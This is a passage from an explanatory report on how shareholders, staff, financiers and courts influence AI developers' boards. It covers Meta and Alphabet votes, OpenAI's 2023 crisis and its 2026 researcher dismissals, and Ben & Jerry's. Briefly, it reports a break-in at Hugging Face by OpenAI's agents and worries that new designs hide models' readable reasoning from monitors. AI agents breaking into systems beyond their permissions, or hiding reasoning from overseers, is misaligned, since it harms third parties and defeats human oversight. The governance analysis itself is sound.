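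It is also unclear whom to count as an outsider. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* excludes every ten-vote share, including those held by insiders other than Page and Brin, and some of these insiders may not have voted with the board. Excluding only Page and Brin, who cast roughly 60% of the votes, gives lower estimates. The true figure probably lies between the two.

Both methods assume that the founders voted as their boards recommended. Neither company publishes results by share class, so outsiders can't check this. A request that Meta publish them failed at a 2026 shareholder vote, winning 20% of all votes, or about 65% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's.

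| Proposal | All votes | Other holders (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Meta, May 2026** | | |
| Report on AI data use | 10.2% | 33% |
| Assessment of data collected by AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11% |
| End of unequal voting | 26.5% | 85% |
| **Alphabet, June 2026** | | |
| Report on AI data use | 12.2% | 31–38% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 23–29% |
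| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 9–11% |
| Equal voting | 31.1% | 79–96% |
| **Microsoft, December 2025** | | |
| Report on AI data use | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Report on human rights due diligence | 26.3% | 26.3% |

The total vote also matters because Rule 14a-8 lets a company refuse a repeat proposal if the last vote on the subject fell below 5%, a threshold that rises to 15% and then 25% after further votes. These percentages include the founder's votes, so a proposal at Meta needs about 16% of the other votes to reach 5%, and about 81% of them to reach 25%. At a company whose founder cast 80% of the votes, no proposal the founder opposed could reach 25%, and the company could eventually refuse a proposal that every other investor supported.

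### Votes on AI

Shareholders at Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft voted on proposals for a report about AI data use. The National Legal and Policy Center filed the proposals at Meta and Alphabet, asking about the risks of improperly using other people's data to build AI. Excluding the founders' votes, support at Meta and Alphabet was more than double that at Microsoft, even though the raw totals at all three were between 10% and 13%.

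The difference between the votes at Meta and Microsoft doesn't prove that insulated boards build up frustration among shareholders, because there are other explanations. Meta has a worse history on privacy than Microsoft, including a €1.2 billion European fine that the proposal's supporters cited. A large fund may also vote yes more freely when it knows the founder will defeat the proposal anyway. At Microsoft, enough yes votes would embarrass a board that the funds otherwise like.

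The vote on AI oversight at Alphabet is a better guide to how a founder-controlled board handles this pressure. A pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. The board opposed the proposal, citing in part the Risk and Compliance Committee it had set up in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the one proposal that could be said to have influenced the company. That reading is generous, because the new committee met once in 2025 and the dates alone cannot show that the request contributed to its creation.

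The boards of Alphabet and Meta have refused to give up founder control, and both opposed shareholder proposals for equal voting. Alphabet's proposal won more than 30% of all votes in 2025 and again in 2026, which means a large majority of shareholders other than the founders supported it. Meta's won about 85% of the votes that were not Zuckerberg's.

The AI proposals in the table concern data, privacy, misinformation and the structure of committees, and none was for longer testing before a release or more safety spending. The Microsoft proposal on human rights, about whether armies and others misuse the company's AI and cloud services, comes closest to a dispute over how customers use dangerous technology. Microsoft's shareholders will vote on it again on 8 December 2026, and the board has again recommended voting no, according to *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), a German stock-market report. So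 a board that ordinary investors could replace has also turned down a request from a quarter of them. Shareholders as a body have so far asked AI developers for very little on safety, and changing their voting rights would not turn those few requests into strong pressure.

### Meta and child safety

Child safety at Meta is the clearest case of shareholders repeatedly pressing one of these companies over harm to the public. The case mostly concerns social media, but the same board and founder also decide how Meta builds AI.

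Investors put child safety proposals to Meta's annual meetings in 2023 and 2024. Supporters calculated that the proposals won 53.8% and 59.1%, respectively, of the votes management didn't control. Zuckerberg's votes ensured that both failed, and Meta's board had no legal duty to act. At 2026 turnout, 59.1% of the votes management didn't control would be about 18% of all votes.

The 2024 proposal at Meta would have narrowly failed even without supervoting shares. If each share had carried one vote, Zuckerberg would still have cast roughly 18% of the votes, and the 59.1% of other votes that supported the proposal would have come to just over 48% of the total. But a board that depended on those other shareholders for its seats would have had good reason to negotiate with them after such a close result.

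In 2026 the investors made a different request. Proxy Impact, acting for several family trusts and joined by religious orders, a hospital group and a Danish pension fund, asked Meta's compensation committee to report on whether it could tie senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. The board called the report unnecessary, saying that Meta already put young people's safety first, citing the built-in protections in its Teen Accounts, and that its bonus plan already took account of "progress on societal issues". The link would not have affected Zuckerberg's pay, because he takes a salary of $1 and no bonus.

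The proposal won 3.4% of all votes, or about 11% of independent votes. The fall from 59% is steep, but the two proposals made different requests, and many funds prefer to leave pay to the board. Support for other proposals at Meta fell too. A proposal on antisemitism and hate won more than 46% of independent votes in 2025, by its proponents' count in *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), and only about 21% in 2026. The fall in support on child safety is therefore weak evidence that investors had stopped worrying about it.

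By then state attorneys general were pursuing the same complaint in court, accusing Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children, misleading the public about the risks and unlawfully collecting data from children under 13. A federal trial opened in Oakland in August 2026. In the first week of testimony jurors heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and the states' lawyers expected to call Zuckerberg, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Reuters' *Meta agrees to pay $18 billion to settle US lawsuits* (2026) reported that four of the states were preparing to seek close to $200 billion in penalties.

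Meta settled on 26 August. The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Meta must pay $12.19 billion of the main sum over ten years, and owes the rest only if rival platforms accept similar terms. Even the headline maximum of $18 billion comes to $1.8 billion a year, about 2% of Meta's operating income in 2025.

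The product conditions in Meta's settlement probably matter more than the money. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* lists a two-hour daily limit that only parents can switch off, forced breaks, and a halt to push notifications at certain times. Meta (2026) also agreed to block teenagers from its apps at night by default, and called on TikTok and YouTube to do the same. Scientific American (2026) notes that the company denied all wrongdoing. The deal was subject to court approval when the California attorney general announced it, and two days later China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal judge had approved the main settlement.

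Courts and states got changes from Meta that shareholders had not, because Zuckerberg's votes decide every shareholder resolution but have no effect on a jury. Anyone judging a founder-controlled company should therefore look first at which governments can sue it and for how much, and then at shareholder votes.

The case does not show that Meta is less responsive than a company with an ordinary board. The states, with a jury, sworn testimony from Meta's staff and a possible claim of $200 billion, put far more pressure on Meta than the shareholders did with a nonbinding request for a report. A widely held company might well have refused to produce the report and settled the lawsuit too.

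The votes do not rule out shareholder influence. Meta introduced Teen Accounts under pressure from investors, parents, regulators and the states, and no public record separates their effects. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, credits advocates, families and attorneys general with the settlement and does not mention investors.

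It is clearer who pays for the settlement. Zuckerberg bears about 13% of the cost through his economic stake, and the shareholders who could not outvote him bear the other 87%. They may have more to pay, because New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the deal and thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue. New Mexico won its own case and has awards of roughly $942 million against Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

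## How to find influence that no charter grants

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had the power to choose their own successors and owed investors no duty to make a profit. Microsoft owned 49% of the operating company but had no vote on the board. Despite these protections, most of the directors lost their seats.

### The crisis day by day

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation.

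At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's retelling of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim CEO. It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay as president. He quit the same day, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.

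Over the weekend, Microsoft and a group of investors led by the investment firm Thrive Capital privately pressed for Altman's return. Altman ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house in San Francisco, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation. Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, and one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

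On Sunday 19 November the board refused to reinstate Altman. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that the dismissal was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Fan and Nguyen's slightly lower count also puts the share above 90%. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who three days earlier had told Altman he was fired, also signed and publicly expressed regret. On Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

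The directors had withstood Microsoft, the other investors and their own senior managers for two days, and they gave way the day after the staff letter. They were therefore insulated from investors, at least for a weekend, but not from staff. Investors still helped decide the outcome, since the staff could not have threatened to leave so easily if Microsoft had not promised them jobs.

### What the two sides say

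The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. In 2024, Toner said that after years of such behaviour all four directors had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them (Fortune, 2024). She added that after she co-wrote a paper comparing OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board.

Witnesses supported parts of this account under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever said he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip its internal safety board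 (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She also said she did not think he had been telling the truth.

Altman has not accepted these charges. At the trial he mostly asked lawyers to point him to specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board that March. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had neither released the report nor explained its conclusion. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that Musk lost the suit. The verdict did not settle the charges, because the suit concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form and the firing was only part of the evidence.

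When Toner was asked in November 2026 whether she would fire Altman again, she said "of course", according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also said that "we are in pretty bad shape" if the future depends on one person being trustworthy, and argued for structures that involve more people.

The directors' complaint about Altman was over honesty, and the public record does not show that they fired him to stop a particular model. Honesty still matters for safety, because a board cannot oversee managers it cannot believe. But the staff letter was then a demand about who should run the company, so it is weak evidence of how staff would react to a well-explained delay in a release.

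### Three questions for each outside group

A reader can look for this sort of influence by asking what each group outside the charter can withhold, how soon that would hurt the company, and whether the company could replace the group.

| Group | What it can withhold | How soon that hurts | Can the company replace it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Skilled work and knowledge of unfinished models | Within days if most leave together, over months if a few do | A few people, at a price |
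| Financiers | The next round of money | When cash runs short | Yes, while other investors are willing |
| Cloud suppliers | Computing power | At once | Slowly, because another supplier needs spare machines |
| Large customers | Revenue | Usually when a contract comes up for renewal | It depends on how much of the revenue comes from one customer |
| Governments | Contracts, and sometimes permission to sell | From days to years | No |

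Carrying out a threat also harms the people who made it. A supplier that cuts off its largest customer loses that income, and an engineer who resigns may lose shares. A threat is more credible when the people making it have other customers or employers to turn to.

Microsoft scored high on all three questions in 2023. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that Altman had told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. Microsoft was also an investor, and much of its investment probably took the form of cloud computing credits, so it could restrict both OpenAI's funding and its computing power. Its share price fell on news of Altman's firing, so it also had something to lose. Hiring OpenAI's staff would have let it keep much of what it had paid for.

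Outside investors had a less direct route to influence. During the crisis, they were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value the company at zero. These steps hurt the staff rather than the directors, who had little or no stake in the company.

That weekend Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reported that he told them it could not, because Anthropic had a different legal structure. His answer addressed the charter but not other sources of influence. Anthropic's trustees can choose directors, but they cannot make researchers stay, and in 2024 most of the company's recent money had come from Amazon and Google, which also sell cloud computing.

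Outsiders can answer some of these questions from public records. Prospectuses usually describe heavy reliance on a supplier, and US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue. The number of employees who would leave is harder to find out, and OpenAI's directors evidently misjudged it.

### Why shares can turn staff against caution

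Murati and Sutskever had both given the board complaints about Altman, but they also signed the letter demanding his return. Explaining her reasons at the trial, Murati said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his removal. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted him to stay as chief executive even though she thought he was creating chaos.

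*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a financial explanation. Startups have little cash, so they pay scarce staff partly in shares, which gives those staff a reason to favour profit. Employees at most companies have a reason to resist the pursuit of profit, because it can mean lower wages or layoffs, but skilled AI researchers have little to fear from either. The chapter counts them as superstakeholders because they have both shares and scarce skills.

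Suppose a researcher at Brackwater earns $500,000 a year and holds $4 million in shares that she cannot yet sell. The board delays a model by six months, and investors cut their valuation of the company by 15%. Her shares lose $600,000 in value, more than a year's pay. A pension fund with 0.1% of its assets in Brackwater would lose 0.015% of its wealth. She has much more reason than the fund to fight the delay, even though the fund has votes and she may have none.

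OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. A sale of employee shares to Thrive closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Thrive had led the investors' campaign for Altman's return, which the staff had also wanted.

This doesn't prove that money motivated the staff, and the chapter presents its account as speculation. Employees may have liked Altman, resented a decision nobody had explained to them, or wanted their employer to survive. Some safety researchers appear not to have signed, including Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on control of future, more powerful systems, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance. Leike did, however, call on the board to resign. If these researchers held shares like their colleagues, shares alone did not decide who signed. The best test would compare the signing rates of employees with large and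 small holdings, but nobody has published those figures.

Equity can also keep former staff quiet. Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity when he left in 2024 so that he would be free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. It then emerged that OpenAI's contracts had barred former employees from criticising it. Altman said he had not known about the clauses, although he had signed contracts that allowed them. OpenAI began to remove the clauses.

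### Why scarce researchers can press for safety

Staff who want more caution can use the same leverage that brought Altman back. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that criticism from staff and the public has changed companies' behaviour remarkably often for the effort involved. He says this is partly because many people inside want to do the right thing, and partly because companies fear that employees will decide they work for the villains, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

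The OpenAI departures of 2024 show a limit to this kind of influence. Leike resigned in May, complaining that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's total. Transformer counted eight recent departures of people known for concern about safety. Altman agreed with Leike that there was more to do, but OpenAI still closed the team and spread its work across other groups. Leike joined Anthropic.

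The second of the three questions probably explains the difference between these departures and the staff letter. A developer has a problem within days if the engineers who train and run its models walk out, but if its safety researchers leave, the next model may still arrive on schedule and the damage appears only when something goes wrong. Safety staff therefore have the most influence when their departure makes other employees, the press or politicians react. Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had that effect.

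### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and had examined OpenAI's records of the incident.

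The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times. Current models write out their reasoning as they work, and people can read it to catch misbehaviour. The three researchers worried that new designs would hide more of that reasoning. In August, Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build such designs. Balesni says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive. He says he also got permission to talk with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and then shared a version with him that left out company secrets.

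On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt and the three all deny leaking anything.

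OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full. OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved app, but its use was not the only reason for the firings.

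The researchers say OpenAI gave them vague reasons that differed for each of them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni understood that he was fired for talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she reported it herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

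Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak called them a basic security practice, and Sutskever had used them in 2023 to send other directors his evidence against Altman. But a company that had just lost design secrets would have good reason to investigate staff who talked privately with the man it suspected. OpenAI also fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was on Leike's safety team and appears not to have signed the letter supporting Altman. Either strict enforcement of secrecy or a habit of using secrecy rules against critics would explain both sets of dismissals. The investigators also questioned other employees in 2026. The researchers' account would gain support if some of those employees had similar contacts with outsiders, had not argued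 about model designs, and kept their jobs.

The three fired researchers published a letter to the board and its Safety and Security Committee on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to bring in outside safety assessors and to keep its models' reasoning readable, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed about readable reasoning and were finalising contracts with assessors. The company later said it had run a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could publish.

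After firing the researchers, OpenAI thus accepted much of what they had asked for, at least in words. The dismissals have probably still made it harder for staff to press for safety, even if OpenAI's account is true. Employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an auditor are safe. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns. He is not neutral, but his claim is plausible. Three researchers are also much easier to replace than 700 employees, so staff who want to press for safety will have more protection if they act together.

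### Money already promised

Capital can constrain a board even when nobody makes a demand. Anthropic's computing agreements over the eleven months to August 2026 may be worth up to $517 billion, according to an estimate from The Information cited in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Many of the commitments run for years. The paper argues that this money is a bet on speed and will keep companies from slowing down.

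Suppose Brackwater has promised its cloud supplier $200 million a month for three years, whether or not it uses the machines. Other costs are $50 million a month and sales bring in $170 million, so it loses $80 million a month. It has $480 million in the bank. A new model would add $100 million a month in sales and turn the loss into a monthly surplus of $20 million.

The trust's four directors can lawfully vote to delay the model for eight months, and no investor can remove them. But Brackwater would run out of money after six. Before then it would have to raise cash from investors who know it is desperate, and they could make an early release a condition of funding. Brackwater could afford a three-month delay, though it would be left with $240 million instead of $540 million.

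The argument has limits. The figure of "up to" $517 billion may include options that Anthropic does not have to use. A developer with strong sales from existing models can delay a new one without running short of money and use the spare machines for safety testing. Large debts also give the supplier a reason to be patient, because it could lose what it is owed if the customer goes bankrupt.

Boards also have some control over commitments this large, because they can insist on approving them. Brackwater's directors had the most freedom before the company signed the cloud contract, when they could have asked for a right to defer payments during a safety delay or kept a year's cash in reserve. A reader can therefore judge how freely a board can slow down by comparing the company's fixed payments over the next year or two with its cash and its sales from models already on the market.

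## What an insulated board should be expected to do

A board with plenty of cash and few fixed payments can afford to slow down. Writers on corporate governance disagree about whether a board that investors cannot remove will do so when somebody asks.

### Accountability and shelter

According to the accountability argument, an insulated board is less responsive to outside demands than an exposed one. Directors act on demands when they have something to lose by refusing, above all their seats, and insulation removes that risk.

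Directors care about keeping their seats, but also about their reputations, their convictions and the risk of a lawsuit. Boards also differ in how insulated they are. Fried and Reiter report that holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in any 12 months, though the Foundation would name the replacements.

The argument is weakest for groups that never had any power over directors' seats. A researcher at an ordinary startup cannot vote out a director, and neither can a researcher at Brackwater, where a trust elects most of the board. Protecting the board from investors takes no power from either researcher directly, but it can hurt them indirectly because investors sometimes take up other people's demands. At Meta, shareholders put parents' worries about child safety on the ballot, but Mark Zuckerberg's votes were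 enough to defeat the effort.

According to the shelter argument, safety work costs money now, while its benefits come late or never become visible. Investors want profit and can replace the directors of an ordinary company, so those directors cannot do much of what worried staff or the public ask. A board that investors cannot threaten is free to listen to everyone else. The weakness of this argument is that a board free to listen may still not want to.

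The two arguments differ on what investors would have asked for, and so on which stakeholders lose when the board stops listening to investors. The table shows the pressures on Brackwater's board over a proposed delay, with invented strengths.

| Argument | Who wants what | Exposed board | Board insulated from investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shelter | Investors want speed (5), researchers want caution (3), the cloud supplier wants speed (1) | Releases, 6 to 3 | Delays, 3 to 1 |
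| Accountability | Investors want caution (5), staff with shares want speed (3), the supplier wants speed (1) | Delays, 5 to 4 | Releases, 4 to 0 |
| Amoral drift | All three want speed (5, 3 and 1) | Releases, 9 to 0 | Releases, 4 to 0 |

The table leaves out the directors' own opinion. Each time an outside group loses its hold on the board, that opinion counts for more.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out their reasoning. They assume that shareholders care about harm, but only so far as they feel responsible for it. A bidder offers a high price for a "clean" company, planning to make more money by running it "dirty". Each shareholder weighs the extra money against the harm, but discounts the harm by the chance that their shares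 will decide the outcome.

An investor who owns 1,000 shares worth $100 each would gain $10,000 by accepting a bid of $110 a share. If the decision were hers alone, she would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm the bidder would cause. But her shares have perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, so the harm counts for only $5 to her, and she sells. If the other shareholders reason the same way, the company turns dirty, although each of them would have given up five times the gain to keep it clean. Directors who foresee this make the company dirty themselves, so that no bidder can offer more. Hart and Zingales add that directors believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, so companies turn dirty even when no bidder appears.

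The remedies they suggest are forms of insulation, such as shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations, so the theory of amoral drift in its original form supports the shelter argument.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor who writes on corporate governance, was the first to apply the idea to AI companies, and he used it to cast doubt on insulation. According to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, Tallarita argued after OpenAI's 2023 crisis that even creative structures would struggle to contain the profit motive, and that nobody had yet designed a foolproof one. In his view, directors need a reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions, as well as independence from investors and executives. He also wanted them to have more "cognitive distance" from developers, meaning that they should see the risks differently.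 The board that fired Sam Altman may have had too many AI experts to have that distance, and the board that replaced it may have had too many mainstream businesspeople.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* bases the same doubt on staff and suppliers with a stake in future profits, who can press a board as hard as shareholders can. It also describes a legal imbalance at Anthropic. Only the company and groups of long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the terms of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they are unlikely to sue trustees who allow something unsafe and profitable. The trustees' legal risk therefore comes almost entirely from people who want profit. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can apply pressure in favor of safety.

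Trustees and foundation directors may also lose interest in the job. Research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe than in the United States, finds that they are fairly profitable and do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. By early 2025, two of Anthropic's original five trustees had left and not been replaced. The Trust has since filled its seats, but one-year terms may still weaken the trustees' attachment to the job. The same research favours keeping a foundation's directors separate from the company's managers, so that the directors do not adopt the managers' commercial aims. Anthropic does this better than OpenAI, because no trustee was on Anthropic's board in early 2026, whereas most OpenAI Foundation directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

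### Why guardians might do too much

Fried and Reiter describe when the founders of Ben & Jerry's, who once controlled the company through special shares, had reason to support a cause. Either the cause raised profits, or their satisfaction from it outweighed their share of the lost profits. The second condition can be written as

*v* > *s* × *c*,

where *c* is what the cause costs the company, *s* is the decision-maker's share of the ownership, and *v* is what the cause is worth to that person in money.

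A $100 million safety programme costs a sole owner the full amount. At Meta it would cost Zuckerberg, who has a stake of roughly 13%, about $13 million, and it would cost a trustee with no shares nothing. Supervoting shares let a founder keep control with a small stake, which makes both generosity and pet projects cheaper for the founder.

A mission guardian's behavior depends on *v*, how much the guardian cares about the mission. A guardian who cares little has no reason to resist whoever is pressing hardest and may do too little, which is the usual worry. One who cares intensely has no financial reason to stop and may do too much. Pay can't easily correct either problem, because a company can measure profit but not benefit to humanity. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals" and use "double trouble" for cases in which guardians harm investors and also defeat their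 own mission.

They found only three companies that combine outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hershey and Novo Nordisk also have self-appointed controllers, but these want profit much as investors do, because it funds a school in Hershey's case and medical research in Novo Nordisk's. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have a controlling body with a mission but no outside investors.

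### Ben & Jerry's

By 1999, shares in the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company. To complete the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board, on which it filled only two of the 11 seats. The other nine directors chose one another and their successors, and only they could remove a member of their group. They had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and could block uses of the brand that they reasonably judged inconsistent with its integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive, who managed the staff.

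For two decades the two sides mostly settled their disputes in private. The directors say that in 2008 they stopped a plant closure in Waterbury, Vermont, that would have devastated the local economy. If so, a board that its owner could not remove protected a community from that owner, as one would expect from the shelter argument.

Around 2014, campaigners began pressing the board to end sales in territory Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute, became chair in 2018, and in 2020 the board told management to plan an end to those sales. The Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, kept selling there. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so leaving that territory meant leaving Israel.

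In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive had added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board disowned the announcement in a statement to NBC.

At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Customers in Israel brought class actions, and Zinger sued in the United States. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by transferring the Israeli business to him outright, including the right to use the brand in Hebrew. Zinger's licence had been about to expire, so the directors' attempt to end the sales helped make them permanent.

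The directors did win some concessions after they sued. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective, an arrangement later worth $2 million a year for at least ten years. But the two sides soon disagreed about which groups should get the money, and the directors sued again in November 2024.

Unilever then moved its ice-cream brands into a separate business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. In December 2025 Magnum imposed a nine-year limit on directors' service and counted years already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

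Fried and Reiter present this episode as a plain failure, and parts of their account call for caution. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results then, and the press report they cite blames rising commodity prices. They also mention the departure of Unilever's chief executive, which news reports linked to a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK. The lawsuits and the states' sales of shares are firmer evidence of harm to Unilever.

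They also argue that the directors strayed outside their mission, which concerned things like sustainable farming and had to be "nonpartisan". But the mission statement included a commitment to "eliminate injustices" in international communities, so the directors had some basis for their position.

Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, reads the partnership with Unilever more favourably, arguing that the directors' formal control proved "surprisingly resilient" and protected the social mission far better than contractual promises did. Magnum's removal of the directors a few months later weakened that reading. It also weakened Fried and Reiter's description of the board as fully insulated, because the owner could perhaps have removed the directors years earlier by rewriting the bylaws, if the courts uphold the new rules. Fried and Reiter answer that for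 more than four years everyone acted as if the directors were beyond Unilever's reach.

Whatever the courts decide, the Ben & Jerry's board ignored its owner and did what campaigners had asked, though perhaps mainly because its chair agreed with them. It failed because Unilever controlled the staff, the money and the contracts, and could use them to bypass the board. An AI developer's board faces a similar difficulty if it blocks a project and the engineers take the work to a rival. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to take up any profitable work that guardians abandon, and doubt that guardians at only one or two developers would do society much good.

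### How much two failures prove

Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are the only two companies that Fried and Reiter class as having fully insulated guardians, and both had a public meltdown. Two failures out of two don't rule out a much lower failure rate. If each such company had only a 22% chance of failing, both would still fail about one time in twenty.

How long the arrangements lasted also matters. The one at Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before its meltdown, and OpenAI's lasted more than four years after the company took in investors, so there were two meltdowns in about 26 years of combined experience. If the risk is constant, the usual 95% range runs from about one meltdown per company per century to one every three or four years. An investor could reasonably accept the lower rate but not the higher one.

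The comparison also lacks a control group, because Fried and Reiter do not estimate how often ordinary companies dismiss chief executives or provoke boycotts. They doubt that either meltdown would have happened under directors investors had appointed. That seems right for Ben & Jerry's, whose owner opposed the decision from the start.

It is less clear that OpenAI's directors defeated their own mission in 2023. Fried and Reiter fault the directors because Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, whom press reports describe as among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to found rivals. Both might have left anyway. The directors' stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, though Fried and Reiter think safety was part of the motive.

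There are so few companies that reclassifying one changes the record. Fried and Reiter left Anthropic out of the fully insulated group because of its stockholder override. Since the listing, investors can hardly use that override without the founders, so Anthropic now looks much more like a third fully insulated case, and it has had no meltdown.

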